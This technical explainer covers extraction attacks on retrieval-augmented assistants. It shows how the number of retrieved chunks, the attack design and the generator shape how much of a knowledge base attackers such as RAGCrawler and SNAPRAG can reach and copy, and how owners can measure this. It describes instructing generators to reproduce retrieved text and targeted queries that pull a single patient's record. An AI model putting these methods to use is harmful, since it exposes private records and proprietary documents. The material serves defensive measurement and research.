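Real queries reach fewer distinct documents than random ones because the retriever returns the documents closest to the question, and an attacker's questions tend to cluster around subjects that earlier answers revealed. Two questions about stalled backups may each return five tickets, with three appearing in both sets.

Some chunks are also rarely among the nearest matches for any query. Miloš Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that in data with many dimensions, a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points are among the nearest neighbours of almost none. Embedding vectors typically have hundreds of dimensions. A ticket about licence renewal that mentions backups in passing might rank tenth for many questions and in the top five for none. At k = 5, an attacker could send hundreds of queries without retrieving it.

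How hard a chunk is to reach depends on the embedding model. Yao and colleagues replaced one model, BGE, with another, GTE, while keeping k at 10. After 1,000 queries, the change had raised coverage of a sample of COVID-19 papers from 49.4% to 76.5%, but lowered coverage of a collection of conversations between patients and doctors from 80.7% to 72.8%. An owner who changes the embedding model should therefore measure coverage again, even if k stays the same.

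### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Suppose a query about failed restores returns five tickets. If the attacker sends it first, all five are new. If the attacker sends it after 50 other queries, perhaps only two are. A query never gains more by coming later in the series, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let *Y* be the set of chunks that the query returns, *R* the set already retrieved at some point, and *R′* the larger set retrieved by a later point. Then:

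$$|Y \setminus R| \ge |Y \setminus R'|$$

Yao and colleagues prove that this holds on average even when the attacker chooses each question after reading the previous answers, and even when retrieval involves some randomness. Their proof requires the system to handle every query independently, so it doesn't cover an assistant that uses earlier messages to interpret a new one.

A greedy attacker always sends the query expected to return the most new chunks. Because of submodularity, this strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of queries.

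The reason is easiest to see when retrieval is predictable. Suppose the best possible set of N queries would retrieve C chunks. At any point in the greedy series, adding those N queries would close the gap between the attacker's total and C, so at least one of them must close at least 1/N of it. The greedy choice gains at least as much. After N steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/N)^N times C, which is less than C/e, or about 37% of C.

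The 63% is a share of what the best strategy could retrieve, which may be far less than the whole knowledge base. If overlap limits the best strategy to 40% of the tickets, a greedy strategy is guaranteed to reach only about 25%. A real attacker can't follow the greedy strategy exactly, because the retrieved chunks are hidden. RAGCrawler, Yao and colleagues' attack, uses a running record of the facts in earlier answers to estimate the gain, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

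The owner can see which tickets each question retrieves, so they can calculate an upper limit on how many an attacker could retrieve with 200 questions. They first run a large pool of test questions, then have software pick 200 greedily, each time choosing the question that retrieves the most tickets not already retrieved. Questions picked this way always retrieve at least 63.2% as many tickets as the best possible 200 from the pool. If they retrieve 380 of the 1,000 tickets, no other 200 questions from the pool can retrieve more than 380 ÷ 0.632, or about 601. This limit holds only for questions in the pool, so the pool should include many that customers would be unlikely to ask.

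### One attack at several depths

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of k on 1,000 papers from TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 research. The target used the BGE embedding model and Llama 3.1 8B as its generator. Within 1,000 queries, RAGCrawler's coverage reached about 28% at k = 5 and more than 60% at k = 20. In their main experiments, which used k = 10, coverage with the same embedding model and generator was 49.4%.

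| k | Most chunks that 1,000 queries can bring in | Coverage by random draws | Measured coverage | Chunks brought in per new paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 99.3% | about 28% | about 18 |
| 10 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 49.4% | about 20 |
| 20 | 20,000 | over 99.9% | above 60% | up to 33 |

The ceiling would have allowed full coverage after 200 queries at k = 5 and after 50 at k = 20, so something else limited the attack for most of the run. RAGCrawler's 1,000 planned questions covered about 28% of the knowledge base. By the random-draw formula, 66 queries at k = 5 would cover as much.

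Quadrupling k from 5 to 20 slightly more than doubled coverage. Raising k from 5 to 10 added about 21 points, and raising it from 10 to 20 added at least 10. Yao and colleagues attribute the smaller second gain to overlap between the extra documents and those the attack had already reached.

Coverage counts retrieved papers whether or not they appear in the answer, but Yao and colleagues count none for a query that the generator refuses. This rule may exaggerate the effect of k. They told the generator to say when it didn't know an answer, and a prompt with 20 papers is more likely to contain the answer than a prompt with five. If "I don't know" replies counted as refusals, part of the rise in coverage came from fewer refusals rather than wider retrieval.

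The exact percentages are also hard to reproduce. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) reran RAGCrawler on 1,000 TREC-COVID passages, with k = 10, the same generator and a BGE embedding model, and measured 73.4% coverage within 1,000 queries. Yao and colleagues had measured 54.2% when the same small language model wrote the attacker's questions. The 19-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from raising k from 5 to 10. The two teams may have drawn different samples of the collection, which would be enough to change how often results overlap.

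The depth test is therefore good evidence that a larger k exposes more of a collection, but an owner can't assume that a different collection would give the same 28% or 60%.

### How many queries attacks have needed

Yao and colleagues also let RAGCrawler send up to 5,000 queries to four collections of 1,000 documents, all at k = 10.

| Collection | Queries to 50% | Queries to 70% | Queries to 90% |
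|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Random draws | 69 | 120 | 230 |
| Healthcare (patient questions and replies) | 209 | 568 | 2,434 |
| NFCorpus (consumer health) | 200 | 595 | 1,753 |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| TREC-COVID | 1,107 | 4,040 | over 5,000 |

Reaching 70% of the knowledge base took between 8 and 58 times the minimum number of queries. The number of queries needed for each further step also rose steeply. On the healthcare collection, 209 queries were enough to reach the first half, but going from 80% to 90% took another 1,451.

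These counts depend heavily on the attack. Yao and colleagues tested an older attack that builds each new question around keywords from earlier answers. On TREC-COVID, it reached 16.1% of the collection in 1,000 queries and only 19.6% in 5,000. An owner who tested with that attack alone would greatly underestimate how much of the collection an attacker can reach.

SNAPRAG, the attack by Coşğun and colleagues, generates queries that differ from the text it has already collected and instructs the generator to reproduce whatever the system retrieves. Its five targets each held 1,000 documents, with three values of k among them. The next table shows how many queries the attack needed to recover the text of half the documents in each collection. After 1,000 queries, the share of documents recovered was within about one percentage point of coverage on every target.

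| Collection | k | Minimum | Random draws | SNAPRAG | k × queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 3 | 167 | 231 | 997 | 2,991 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 100 | 139 | 942 | 4,710 |
| Neural Bridge (mixed subjects) | 5 | 100 | 139 | 453 | 2,265 |
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 50 | 69 | 219 | 2,190 |
| SciDocs | 10 | 50 | 69 | 208 | 2,080 |

The number of queries varied almost fivefold, but the total number of chunks brought into prompts, shown in the last column, varied much less. On four of the five targets, SNAPRAG needed between 2,080 and 2,991 chunks to collect 500 different ones. We would expect this if the number of queries were inversely proportional to k. The comparison only suggests that relationship, though, because the targets also differ in their documents, embedding models and generators, and the Wikipedia target needed about twice as many chunks as the others.

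A better attack can more than offset a smaller k. On SciDocs, SNAPRAG needed 208 queries for half the collection, while two earlier attacks needed 411 and 1,409. If the system's owner had halved k, doubling the minimum number of queries, an attacker who switched from the slowest method to SNAPRAG would still have needed far fewer queries than before.

The slowest of the three was Pirates of the RAG, which Christian Di Maio and colleagues published in 2024. Zhang and colleagues followed the same attack over a much longer run:

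| Queries | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 500 | 30.4% |
| 1,000 | 47.0% |
| 2,000 | 62.7% |
| 4,000 | 78.2% |
| 5,000 | 82.2% |
| 6,000 | 83.7% |

Zhang and colleagues don't name the collection for this run, but it must be one of their two small ones, which have 3,633 and 5,183 documents. At five chunks per query, 500 queries can retrieve at most 2,500 documents. That is 4.3% of their financial collection and 0.4% of the Enron emails, well below the 30.4% coverage in this run. The last 1,000 queries added 1.5 percentage points, which is about 54 documents in the smaller collection or 78 in the larger. By then, the attack was finding one new document for every 13 to 18 queries.

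### From small collections to large ones

Most of these counts come from collections of 1,000 documents, and many companies store far more. Yao and colleagues drew their samples from collections of 5,400 to 171,300 documents. Using two statistical tests, they found no meaningful difference in the spread of subjects between each sample and its full collection.

Even a representative sample has far fewer documents to retrieve than the full collection. At k = 10, retrieving half of the full TREC-COVID collection takes at least 8,565 queries, compared with 50 for the sample. Yao and colleagues argue that RAGCrawler suits large collections because the work of planning each question doesn't depend on the collection's size, but the number of questions needed to reach the same share of the collection still grows with it.

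Overlap may change with size too. Zhang and colleagues ran Pirates of the RAG on four complete collections, with 200 queries and five chunks per query, so the most it could retrieve was 1,000 documents. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the generator:

| Collection | Documents | Different documents retrieved | Expected from random draws | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 505 | 875 | 13.9% |
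| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 5,183 | 529 | 910 | 10.2% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 654 | 991 | 1.1% |
| Enron emails | 577,401 | 884 | 999 | 0.15% |

The attack retrieved more documents from the larger collections, but these made up a much smaller share of each collection. The collections also differ in subject matter, so size may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues also dropped chunks with a similarity score below 0.75, so some queries may have returned fewer than five chunks. Even so, a test on a small sample is likely to overstate the share of a large collection that an attacker could copy, and may understate the number of documents.

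An owner can make a rough estimate by assuming that an attack on the full collection would need the same multiple of the minimum number of queries as an attack on the sample. RAGCrawler needed 1,107 queries to reach half of the TREC-COVID sample, about 22 times the minimum. At the same multiple, reaching half of the full collection would take about 190,000 queries. The true figure could be much lower if queries overlap less in a large collection, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it can't be lower than the minimum of 8,565.

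Qi and colleagues define an attack by its target, which can be any subset of the knowledge base, so the minimum number of queries depends on the size of that subset. If 300 tickets describe security breaches, retrieving half of them at k = 5 takes at least 30 queries, whether the company stores 1,000 tickets or a million. An owner should work out the minimum for the most sensitive documents as well as for the whole collection.

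### What the queries cost

Yao and colleagues quote a price of $20 per 1,000 requests, which is at the high end for the service they chose. Google has since renamed the service Agent Search, and Google Cloud's *Agent Search pricing* lists $20 as the rate for healthcare search. Ordinary searches with generated answers cost $4 per 1,000 queries, or $8 with more advanced answers.

| Attack and result | Queries | At $4 per 1,000 | At $20 per 1,000 |
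|---|---|---|---|
| SNAPRAG, half of 1,000 documents | 208 to 997 | $0.83 to $3.99 | $4.16 to $19.94 |
| RAGCrawler, 70% of 1,000 documents | 568 to 4,040 | $2.27 to $16.16 | $11.36 to $80.80 |
| Pirates of the RAG, 83.7% in the long run | 6,000 | $24 | $120 |

Google charges these fees to the business that runs the assistant, so an attacker pays them only if the business passes them on. On a free help page or a flat subscription, an extra question costs the attacker nothing.

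Reaching half of the full TREC-COVID collection would take an extrapolated 190,000 queries, which would cost $760 at the lower rate. That is still little money for a valuable collection, but 190,000 queries from one customer would be much easier to notice than 200.

Some services charge by the token instead. Coşğun and colleagues recorded the tokens that SNAPRAG used to recover half of each collection and applied prices from October 2026. The target's model would cost $0.33 to $0.60 at GPT-6 Luna rates and $33.45 to $60.34 at GPT-6 Astra rates. These figures are for the same traffic, and since the attack wasn't run against either model, it might not succeed there.

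Under token pricing, a smaller k raises the attacker's bill only a little, because each query also carries less text. In the runs that Coşğun and colleagues used for the cost estimates, the BioASQ target at k = 3 took 910 queries and the TREC-COVID target at k = 10 took 209. The BioASQ attack needed more than four times as many queries, but at GPT-6 Sol's prices it cost only 43% more, $12.07 against $8.43. The documents differed, so the comparison is loose.

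Time may matter more than money. The average times that Coşğun and colleagues report imply that each of these attacks took 22 to 27 hours on two graphics processors, one for the target and one for the attacker. Much of the delay comes from SNAPRAG preparing many more queries than it sends. In the attack on SciDocs, it generated 2,426 candidate queries and sent 214.

### What a smaller k buys

Halving k doubles the minimum number of queries, but the actual increase can be larger or smaller. The number can more than double because a chunk that ranks fifteenth for one question may not reach the top ten for any other. The increase is smaller when earlier queries have already retrieved the chunks that a smaller k removes. RAGCrawler passed 60% of the TREC-COVID sample within 1,000 queries at k = 20 but needed 1,972 to do so at k = 10, at least roughly double the number of queries.

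An owner can measure coverage at several depths by running a fixed series of test questions once at k = 20. The system logs the identifiers of the retrieved chunks in their final order, after any reranking. The owner then counts the distinct chunks that appear in the first 5, 10 and 20 results across all the questions. Plotting each count against the number of questions shows where coverage levels off. An attack that adapts its questions to earlier answers needs a separate run at each depth, because different answers at each k would lead to different questions.

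For the support assistant, lowering k from 10 to 5 raises the minimum number of queries needed to retrieve half the tickets from 50 to 100. At $4 per 1,000 queries, the extra 50 cost 20 cents. In the invented figures used earlier, the same change lowers accuracy from 79.6% to 76.0%. The added protection isn't worth the lost accuracy if customers can ask as many questions as they like. But if the owner can limit each customer to 60 queries, the change lowers the most that one customer can retrieve from 600 tickets to 300.

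## Measuring how much retrieved text appears in answers

A customer whose 60 questions bring 300 tickets into prompts may still see little of their text, because a ticket leaks only to the extent that the generator's answers reveal its contents. An ordinary answer about a stalled backup might use two sentences from one of the five retrieved tickets and nothing from the others, while an answer to an attacker might reproduce all five in full. Raising k gives the generator more text that it could reveal, but experiments have given conflicting results on how much of the extra text reaches the attacker.

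### Retrieval variety and trigger rate

Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval and copying separately in LeakDojo. Retrieval variety is the number of different chunks that an attack retrieves, divided by k × N, the most that N queries could retrieve. The leakage score is the number of different chunks that the answers reproduce, again divided by k × N. In their main tests, with six attacks, six generators and four collections, this score came close to retrieval variety multiplied by the trigger rate, the share of queries that lead to any copying:

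$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{variety} \times \text{trigger rate}$$

For example, one attack on a collection of scientific abstracts, with GPT-5.1 as the generator, had a variety of 47.6% and a trigger rate of 92.5%. The product of these two rates is 44.0%, close to the measured score of 43.4%. With 200 queries and five chunks per query, the attack retrieved 476 different abstracts on average and copied 434 of them.

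To check that variety and trigger rate are independent, Zhang and colleagues combined each attack's queries with each attack's copying instruction, using the generator Qwen3-8B. With the queries from Pirates of the RAG, variety stayed between 62.3% and 63.4% under all six instructions, while the trigger rate ranged from 47.5% to 99.5%. Leakage rose with the trigger rate, from 29.8% to 63.2%. For another attack, variety changed more with the instruction, ranging from 18.5% to 48.1%, possibly because the retriever embeds the instruction along with the rest of the query.

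The trigger rate depends on the combination of attack and generator. The next table shows two attacks on the Enron emails, Pirates of the RAG and RAG-Thief (Changyue Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Each attack could have copied at most 1,000 emails.

| Attack | Generator | Variety | Trigger rate | Emails copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | GPT-5.1 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 33 |
| RAG-Thief | Qwen3-235B | 66.0% | 98.5% | 653 |
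| Pirates of the RAG | GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 832 |
| Pirates of the RAG | Qwen3-235B | 81.2% | 58.5% | 462 |

A low trigger rate under one attack is weak evidence that a generator is safe. GPT-5.1 appears to leak little when tested with RAG-Thief alone. LeakDojo also includes an attack that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Good and The Bad*. That attack had a variety of about 87% with both generators, but it extracted 695 emails from GPT-5.1 and only 5 from Qwen3-235B, so Qwen3-235B could look just as safe if tested with that attack alone.

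Generators that follow instructions better tend to leak more. Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger rate with scores on IFEval, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions, and found a correlation of r = 0.578 (p = 0.039). Based on r², instruction-following appears to account for about a third of the variation in trigger rate between models, so individual models can depart from the trend.

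A correlation across different models can't establish the cause, because the models also differ in size and safety training. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared each of four models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuning raised the similarity between the answers and the retrieved text by an average of 65.76 points on a 100-point scale. Upgrading the generator may therefore increase leakage even if k stays the same.

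### How many chunks one answer copies

The product formula assumes that if a generator copies one chunk, it usually copies the others too. The trigger rate counts an answer once, whether it reproduces one chunk or five.

In further LeakDojo runs, which used questions from the benchmark collections themselves, this assumption failed and the formula overestimated leakage. On the scientific abstracts, Qwen3-32B had a variety of 82.8% and a trigger rate of 26.0%, so the formula predicts leakage of 21.5%. The measured score was 5.9%, with 52 answers copying only 59 different abstracts, or just over one each. On a collection of financial texts, the formula predicted 78.1% for Gemma 3 27B, and the measured score was 48.0%. The model copied 480 different chunks in 180 answers, or 2.7 each.

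A more complete account therefore needs the number of chunks per answer:

$$\text{different chunks copied} = N \times t \times m \times u$$

Here *t* is the trigger rate, *m* is the average number of chunks copied in an answer that copies any, and *u* is the share of those copies that are new to the attacker. This equation is exact because it only splits the total into parts. If *m* equals k and *u* equals the retrieval variety, dividing by k × N gives the product formula.

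A larger k can change all three quantities. It raises the highest possible value of *m*, but the generator may not copy the extra chunks. The values below are from an invented example of 200 queries to the support assistant.

| k | Answers that copy | Tickets per copying answer | Share that are new | Different tickets copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 3 | 62.5% | 150 |
| 10 | 70 | 5 | 60% | 210 |

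Doubling k increases the number of copied tickets by 40%, even though the trigger rate, the share of answers containing any copied text, falls from 40% to 35%. An owner who looked only at the trigger rate would wrongly conclude that the larger k was safer.

The product formula can also underestimate leakage, because a chunk that the system retrieves more than once has several chances to leak. If a ticket enters two prompts and has an independent 40% chance of appearing in each answer, it has a 64% chance of appearing in at least one. In one LeakDojo test with Qwen3-8B, multiplying a variety of 37.9% by a trigger rate of 39.5% gave a predicted score of 15.0%, while the measured score was 18.8%.

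### Early depth tests on emails and medical dialogues

Zeng and colleagues sent 250 untargeted queries to a system holding the Enron emails, at k = 1, 2 and 4, using two generators that were already common in 2023. They counted an email as closely copied if its similarity to the answer exceeded 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much text two passages share in the same order. They also counted the different passages of at least 20 tokens that the answers reproduced word for word.

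| Generator | k | Emails retrieved | Answers with a close copy | Emails closely copied | Exact excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1 | 239 | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2 | 475 | 68 | 114 | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4 | 921 | 50 | 127 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 239 | 125 | 121 | 118 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 475 | 120 | 213 | 123 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 921 | 89 | 240 | 101 |

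Raising k from 1 to 4 almost quadrupled the number of different emails retrieved. The number of emails closely copied rose by 61% with Llama 2 and roughly doubled with GPT-3.5, while the number of exact excerpts fell slightly with both models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't process so much text coherently and copied part of one document instead of all of them.

The product formula has the same weakness on these results. For GPT-3.5, it predicts about 120 closely copied emails at k = 1, close to the measured 121, but at k = 4 it predicts 328 when the answers copied only 240. For Llama 2 at k = 4, it predicts 184, compared with 127 measured. The generators copied a smaller part of each prompt as k grew.

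The two measures of copying differ widely for GPT-3.5 at k = 4. The 89 answers that copied text closely matched 240 emails, or 2.7 each, but contained only 101 exact excerpts. Emails often quote or forward one another, so one copied email may resemble several. Another test in the paper supports this explanation. At k = 2, 121 answers closely matched 208 Enron emails, while 125 answers about medical dialogues closely matched only 112 dialogues.

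Zeng and colleagues also tried targeted attacks. On a collection of conversations between patients and doctors, the number of conversations leaked about particular diseases rose with k. On the Enron emails, where the targets were personal details such as phone numbers, it didn't:

| k | Llama 2 7B: emails retrieved | Llama 2 7B: details leaked | GPT-3.5: emails retrieved | GPT-3.5: details leaked |
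|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 140 | 164 | 200 |
| 2 | 322 | 107 | 312 | 224 |
| 4 | 617 | 110 | 583 | 147 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Two other runs in the same paper, with Llama 2, k = 2 and the same embedding model, found 80 and 100 details instead of 107. The results are good evidence that leakage didn't grow in proportion to k, but they are too noisy to show that a larger k protects personal details.

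### A test in which more chunks meant more copying

In 2024, Qi and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the 2026 benchmark, found the opposite, that more chunks led to more copied text at every chunk length they compared. They gave Mistral 7B Instruct one, two, four or eight chunks from recent Wikipedia articles, with six chunk lengths for each number of chunks. The retrieved text totaled 128 to 4,096 tokens.

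Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. Qi and colleagues counted the characters each answer copied, while Zeng and colleagues counted distinct emails and excerpts. If a model copies one and a half tickets instead of one, the copied length rises by half, but the number of complete tickets doesn't change. A character count for each answer also doesn't show whether text is repeated across answers, so copying the same article in 50 answers looks as serious as copying 50 different articles.

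In the same experiment, one chunk of 4,096 tokens led to much more copying than eight chunks of 512, although the total amount of retrieved text was the same. Qi and colleagues suggest that a single coherent passage is easier to copy. When a chunk ended in the middle of a sentence, the model tended to invent a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk. Splitting the articles only at the ends of sentences increased copying in all four configurations they tried.

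An owner who lowers k but makes the chunks longer may not reduce copying. Two 2,000-token sections of a manual could leak more text than eight 500-token chunks. Sentence-based splitting makes chunks more useful to customers but also easier to copy. Comparisons between values of k should therefore use the same chunking.

### Images and recordings

Systems that retrieve images have a stricter limit on what one answer can reveal. *Beyond Text* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) varied k from 1 to 4 in systems that retrieve images or audio recordings. Raising k consistently retrieved more items, but the answers reproduced hardly any more of them.

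For images, the main reason is that the generator usually produces only one picture per answer. At k = 2 and k = 3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced as many images as it had received for only two of 250 queries. At k = 4, no answer contained more than one image. In the equation above, *m* therefore stayed at about 1. Some answers also blended several retrieved images into one that didn't closely match any of them.

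Refusals also increased. Gemini rejected no requests at k = 1, 12 at k = 2, 27 at k = 3 and 25 at k = 4. Prompts with more items may have been more likely to trigger the safety system.

The limit of one picture per answer doesn't apply to written answers. But there was still little increase in the tests when the generators described the images or transcribed the recordings, because they tended to merge the descriptions of different items. These results are similar to those of Zeng and colleagues, although they cover only small values of k.

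Leakage can be high even when it stays nearly flat as k increases. In a test with medical images, 500 queries at k = 1 retrieved 101 different images, and Gemini produced near-copies of 81 of them. In a test with handwritten pages, it revealed the text of all 75 retrieved pages. Leakage couldn't rise much with k because retrieving one item per query already exposed most of what the attack had found.

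### Generators that copy nearly everything

More recent text attacks come much closer to copying every retrieved chunk. SNAPRAG recovered the text of nearly every document it reached, even at k = 10. The generators were small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so copying ten documents doesn't require a leading model.

Coşğun and colleagues measured how much the generator's mistakes slowed the attack. On the Neural Bridge collection, at k = 5, SNAPRAG needed 453 queries to recover half the documents, compared with 412 for a hypothetical version that received the retrieved chunks directly, without copying errors. Obtaining the text through the generator therefore took only about 10% more queries. With such a generator, *m* is close to k, and almost every chunk added to the prompt by raising k can leak.

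Answers have to be long to reproduce much of the retrieved text. Based on the token counts Coşğun and colleagues report, SNAPRAG's answers averaged about 1,020 tokens on the BioASQ target (k = 3) and about 3,260 on TREC-COVID (k = 10). The TREC-COVID answers were 84% as long as the prompts that produced them.

A limit on answer length would therefore change the effect of k. If the longest possible answer has *T* tokens and a typical chunk has *c*, one answer can hold at most *T*/*c* complete chunks:

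$$m \le \min\left(k, \frac{T}{c}\right)$$

If each ticket is 300 tokens long and answers are limited to 1,500 tokens, the support assistant can copy at most five complete tickets into one answer. Raising k from 5 to 10 doesn't raise this limit, although an attacker could ask for the other five tickets in a later query. An experiment with short answers may therefore find that k hardly matters, even though the same system would leak much more at a larger k if its answers were longer.

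Answer length and better copying explain some of the disagreement between studies, but the studies also measure different things. RAGCrawler reached far more documents at a larger k, but it measured coverage, which doesn't depend on how much the generator copies. Zeng and colleagues counted retrieved text only if it appeared in the answer, and the amount their generators copied didn't increase in proportion to the prompt.

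Comparing results across papers can't settle how much k matters, because the papers also differ in many other ways. In their 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues note that earlier studies used different versions of the same collections, different embedding models and generators, and different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Some studies stored whole records, and others stored fixed-length chunks.

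### Reaching documents without copying them

Some attacks make the system retrieve much of a collection, but its answers copy almost none of the text. Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler and SNAPRAG on the same five targets, with 1,000 documents in each and a budget of 1,000 queries.

| Collection | k | RAGCrawler: coverage | RAGCrawler: extraction rate | SNAPRAG: coverage | SNAPRAG: extraction rate |
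|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 3 | 49.0% | 0.1% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 63.9% | 1.0% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| Neural Bridge | 5 | 38.4% | 0.4% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 73.4% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| SciDocs | 10 | 84.1% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

On SciDocs, RAGCrawler reached 841 papers, but the answers it received reproduced only 5 of them nearly word for word. Its ordinary-looking questions lead the generator to paraphrase and combine the retrieved documents. An owner who measured only the extraction rate would see almost no leakage on any of these targets.

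A low extraction rate might be acceptable to a publisher whose main concern is the wording of its books, but not to the owner of the support assistant, because a paraphrased repair procedure is as useful to a competitor as the original ticket.

Coverage, by contrast, can exaggerate what the attacker learned. If the system retrieves ten tickets about stalled backups and the answer uses one, all ten count towards coverage. Raising k from 5 to 10 could therefore increase coverage considerably while barely changing the answers.

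For attacks that rely on paraphrase, the amount of information leaked therefore lies between the extraction rate and coverage. The owner can estimate it by sampling tickets and listing a few facts unique to each, such as an unusual error code and the setting that fixed it. After a test attack, the owner counts how many of these facts appear in the answers, in any wording. Running the same test without retrieval shows which facts the generator can produce without the tickets. A language model can do the counting if a person checks some of its decisions.

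Repeating this count at several values of k shows whether the extra tickets affect the answers. Answering an honest customer's question usually takes only a few facts, so the number of facts per answer may level off well before coverage does.

### Percentages that fall while leakage rises

Dividing a leakage score by k × N lets readers compare how efficiently different attacks use the same number of chunks. The result is misleading when k changes, because a larger k also raises the denominator.

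Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries to a store of 100,000 tickets. At k = 5, the attacker can copy at most 1,000 tickets, so a score of 60% means 600 were copied. At k = 20, the maximum is 4,000, so a score of 30% means 1,200 were copied, twice as many as at k = 5 even though the score is half as high.

Zeng and colleagues found the same effect with real data. GPT-3.5's answers closely copied 121 emails at k = 1 and 240 at k = 4. Dividing these totals by the number of chunks that 250 queries could retrieve gives scores of 48% and 24%. The percentages alone could therefore make k = 4 look safer, even though the answers copied almost twice as many emails.

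The problem is worse for small collections, where k × N can be larger than the knowledge base. For the support assistant, 200 queries at k = 20 could bring 4,000 chunks into prompts, but there are only 1,000 tickets, so an attacker who copied every ticket would score only 25%. SNAPRAG recovered 92.1% of the TREC-COVID documents with 1,000 queries at k = 10, which gives a score of 9.2%. On BioASQ, at k = 3, it recovered 50.2%, which gives a score of 16.7%.

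Dividing by the size of the knowledge base avoids this problem, but it makes large collections look safe. In 2024, Qi and colleagues extracted text from GPTs, the customized assistants that users could build in ChatGPT. With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection. That was about 32,000 words from the book and 47,000 from the Wikipedia collection.

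To compare values of k, the owner should keep the number of queries fixed and report how many different chunks the answers copy and what share of the knowledge base those chunks make up. The average number of copied tokens per answer is also useful when chunks vary in length.

### Scoring an answer against several chunks

Measuring copying requires a log of the retrieved chunks in each prompt and the resulting answer. Software then compares the answer with each chunk, because finding only the best match doesn't show how many chunks leaked.

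ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, though other words may come between them. Its recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the chunk:

$$\text{recall}(c, A) = \frac{\text{longest shared sequence of } c \text{ and } A}{\text{length of } c}$$

In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues count a chunk as leaked if its recall against the answer exceeds 0.5. They use recall rather than the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the answer that comes from the chunk. F1 falls when the answer contains anything else, including other copied chunks.

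The difference becomes important as k grows. Suppose an answer perfectly copies *j* chunks of equal length that have no words in common. The recall for each is 1, but the precision is only 1/*j*, so:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{j}}{1 + \frac{1}{j}} = \frac{2}{j + 1}$$

An answer that copies one chunk and nothing else has an F1 score of 1 against that chunk. If it copies two chunks of equal length, its score against each is 0.67, and with five it is 0.33. A test that requires a score above 0.5 would therefore detect both copied chunks in the two-chunk answer but none in the five-chunk answer. The owner might conclude that raising k had stopped the copying, when it had made the copying harder to detect. Coşğun and colleagues also use F1, but they avoid this problem by first splitting the answer into separate passages.

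Recall can produce false alarms, because a long answer may contain many of a short chunk's common words in the same order by chance. Longer answers at a larger k make this more likely. The owner can reduce the risk by also looking for long unbroken matches. Zhang and colleagues count only unbroken matches of at least 50 tokens when they measure how completely an attack recovers a chunk. Tickets shorter than 50 tokens would need a lower minimum.

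The threshold can change the measured leakage considerably. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the generator, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the measured leakage from Zeng and colleagues' attack on the Enron emails from 24.8% to 12.0%. For Pirates of the RAG, the same change lowered leakage only from 74.8% to 68.6%, because that attack mostly obtained complete copies. An owner should choose one threshold before the test and use it at every k.

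Repeated runs are also necessary. Zhang and colleagues ran one attack five times, changing the generator's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. Leakage ranged from 39.4% to 56.5% and didn't rise or fall steadily with temperature. Most of the variation came from differences in what the attack retrieved, since different answers led it to different queries. A single run at k = 10 could therefore leak 10 percentage points more than one at k = 5 even if k had no effect.

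## Checking for leaks that a smaller number does not prevent

An attacker looking for a single fact needs the right record to enter just one prompt. A small k slows bulk copying, but it protects a record much less when the attacker can already describe it, because that record tends to rank first and is then retrieved even at k = 1.

### One patient record among 10,000

Suppose a clinic's assistant draws on 10,000 patient records, each stored as one chunk. A former colleague of one patient wants to know the patient's diagnosis. The colleague knows that the patient is a violinist who broke a wrist cycling in May, and asks about a case with those details. Hardly any other record matches them, whereas a vague query about how the clinic treats broken wrists matches 400 records about equally well.

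The table shows the chance that the patient's record enters the prompt. The figures for the specific query are invented.

| Query | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 90% | 99% |
| Vague | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Cutting k from 10 to 1 makes the vague query one-tenth as likely to retrieve the record, but lowers the specific query's chance by only nine percentage points. One specific query is likely to be enough at either setting, while the colleague would need 28 vague queries for an even chance of retrieving the record at k = 10 and 277 at k = 1, if each acted like a fresh random draw from the 400 records.

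After the specific query at k = 1, coverage is 0.01%. An owner who monitored only coverage would see almost no leakage, even if the answer revealed the patient's whole history.

A smaller k does protect other patients. At k = 10, the specific query also retrieves the records of at least nine other people, probably with similar injuries, and the answer may mention them.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote detailed but ordinary-looking questions about particular documents and sent them to a system with k = 3. Even after rewording the questions, the system retrieved the right document for 93% to 99% of them, depending on the collection and the embedding model.

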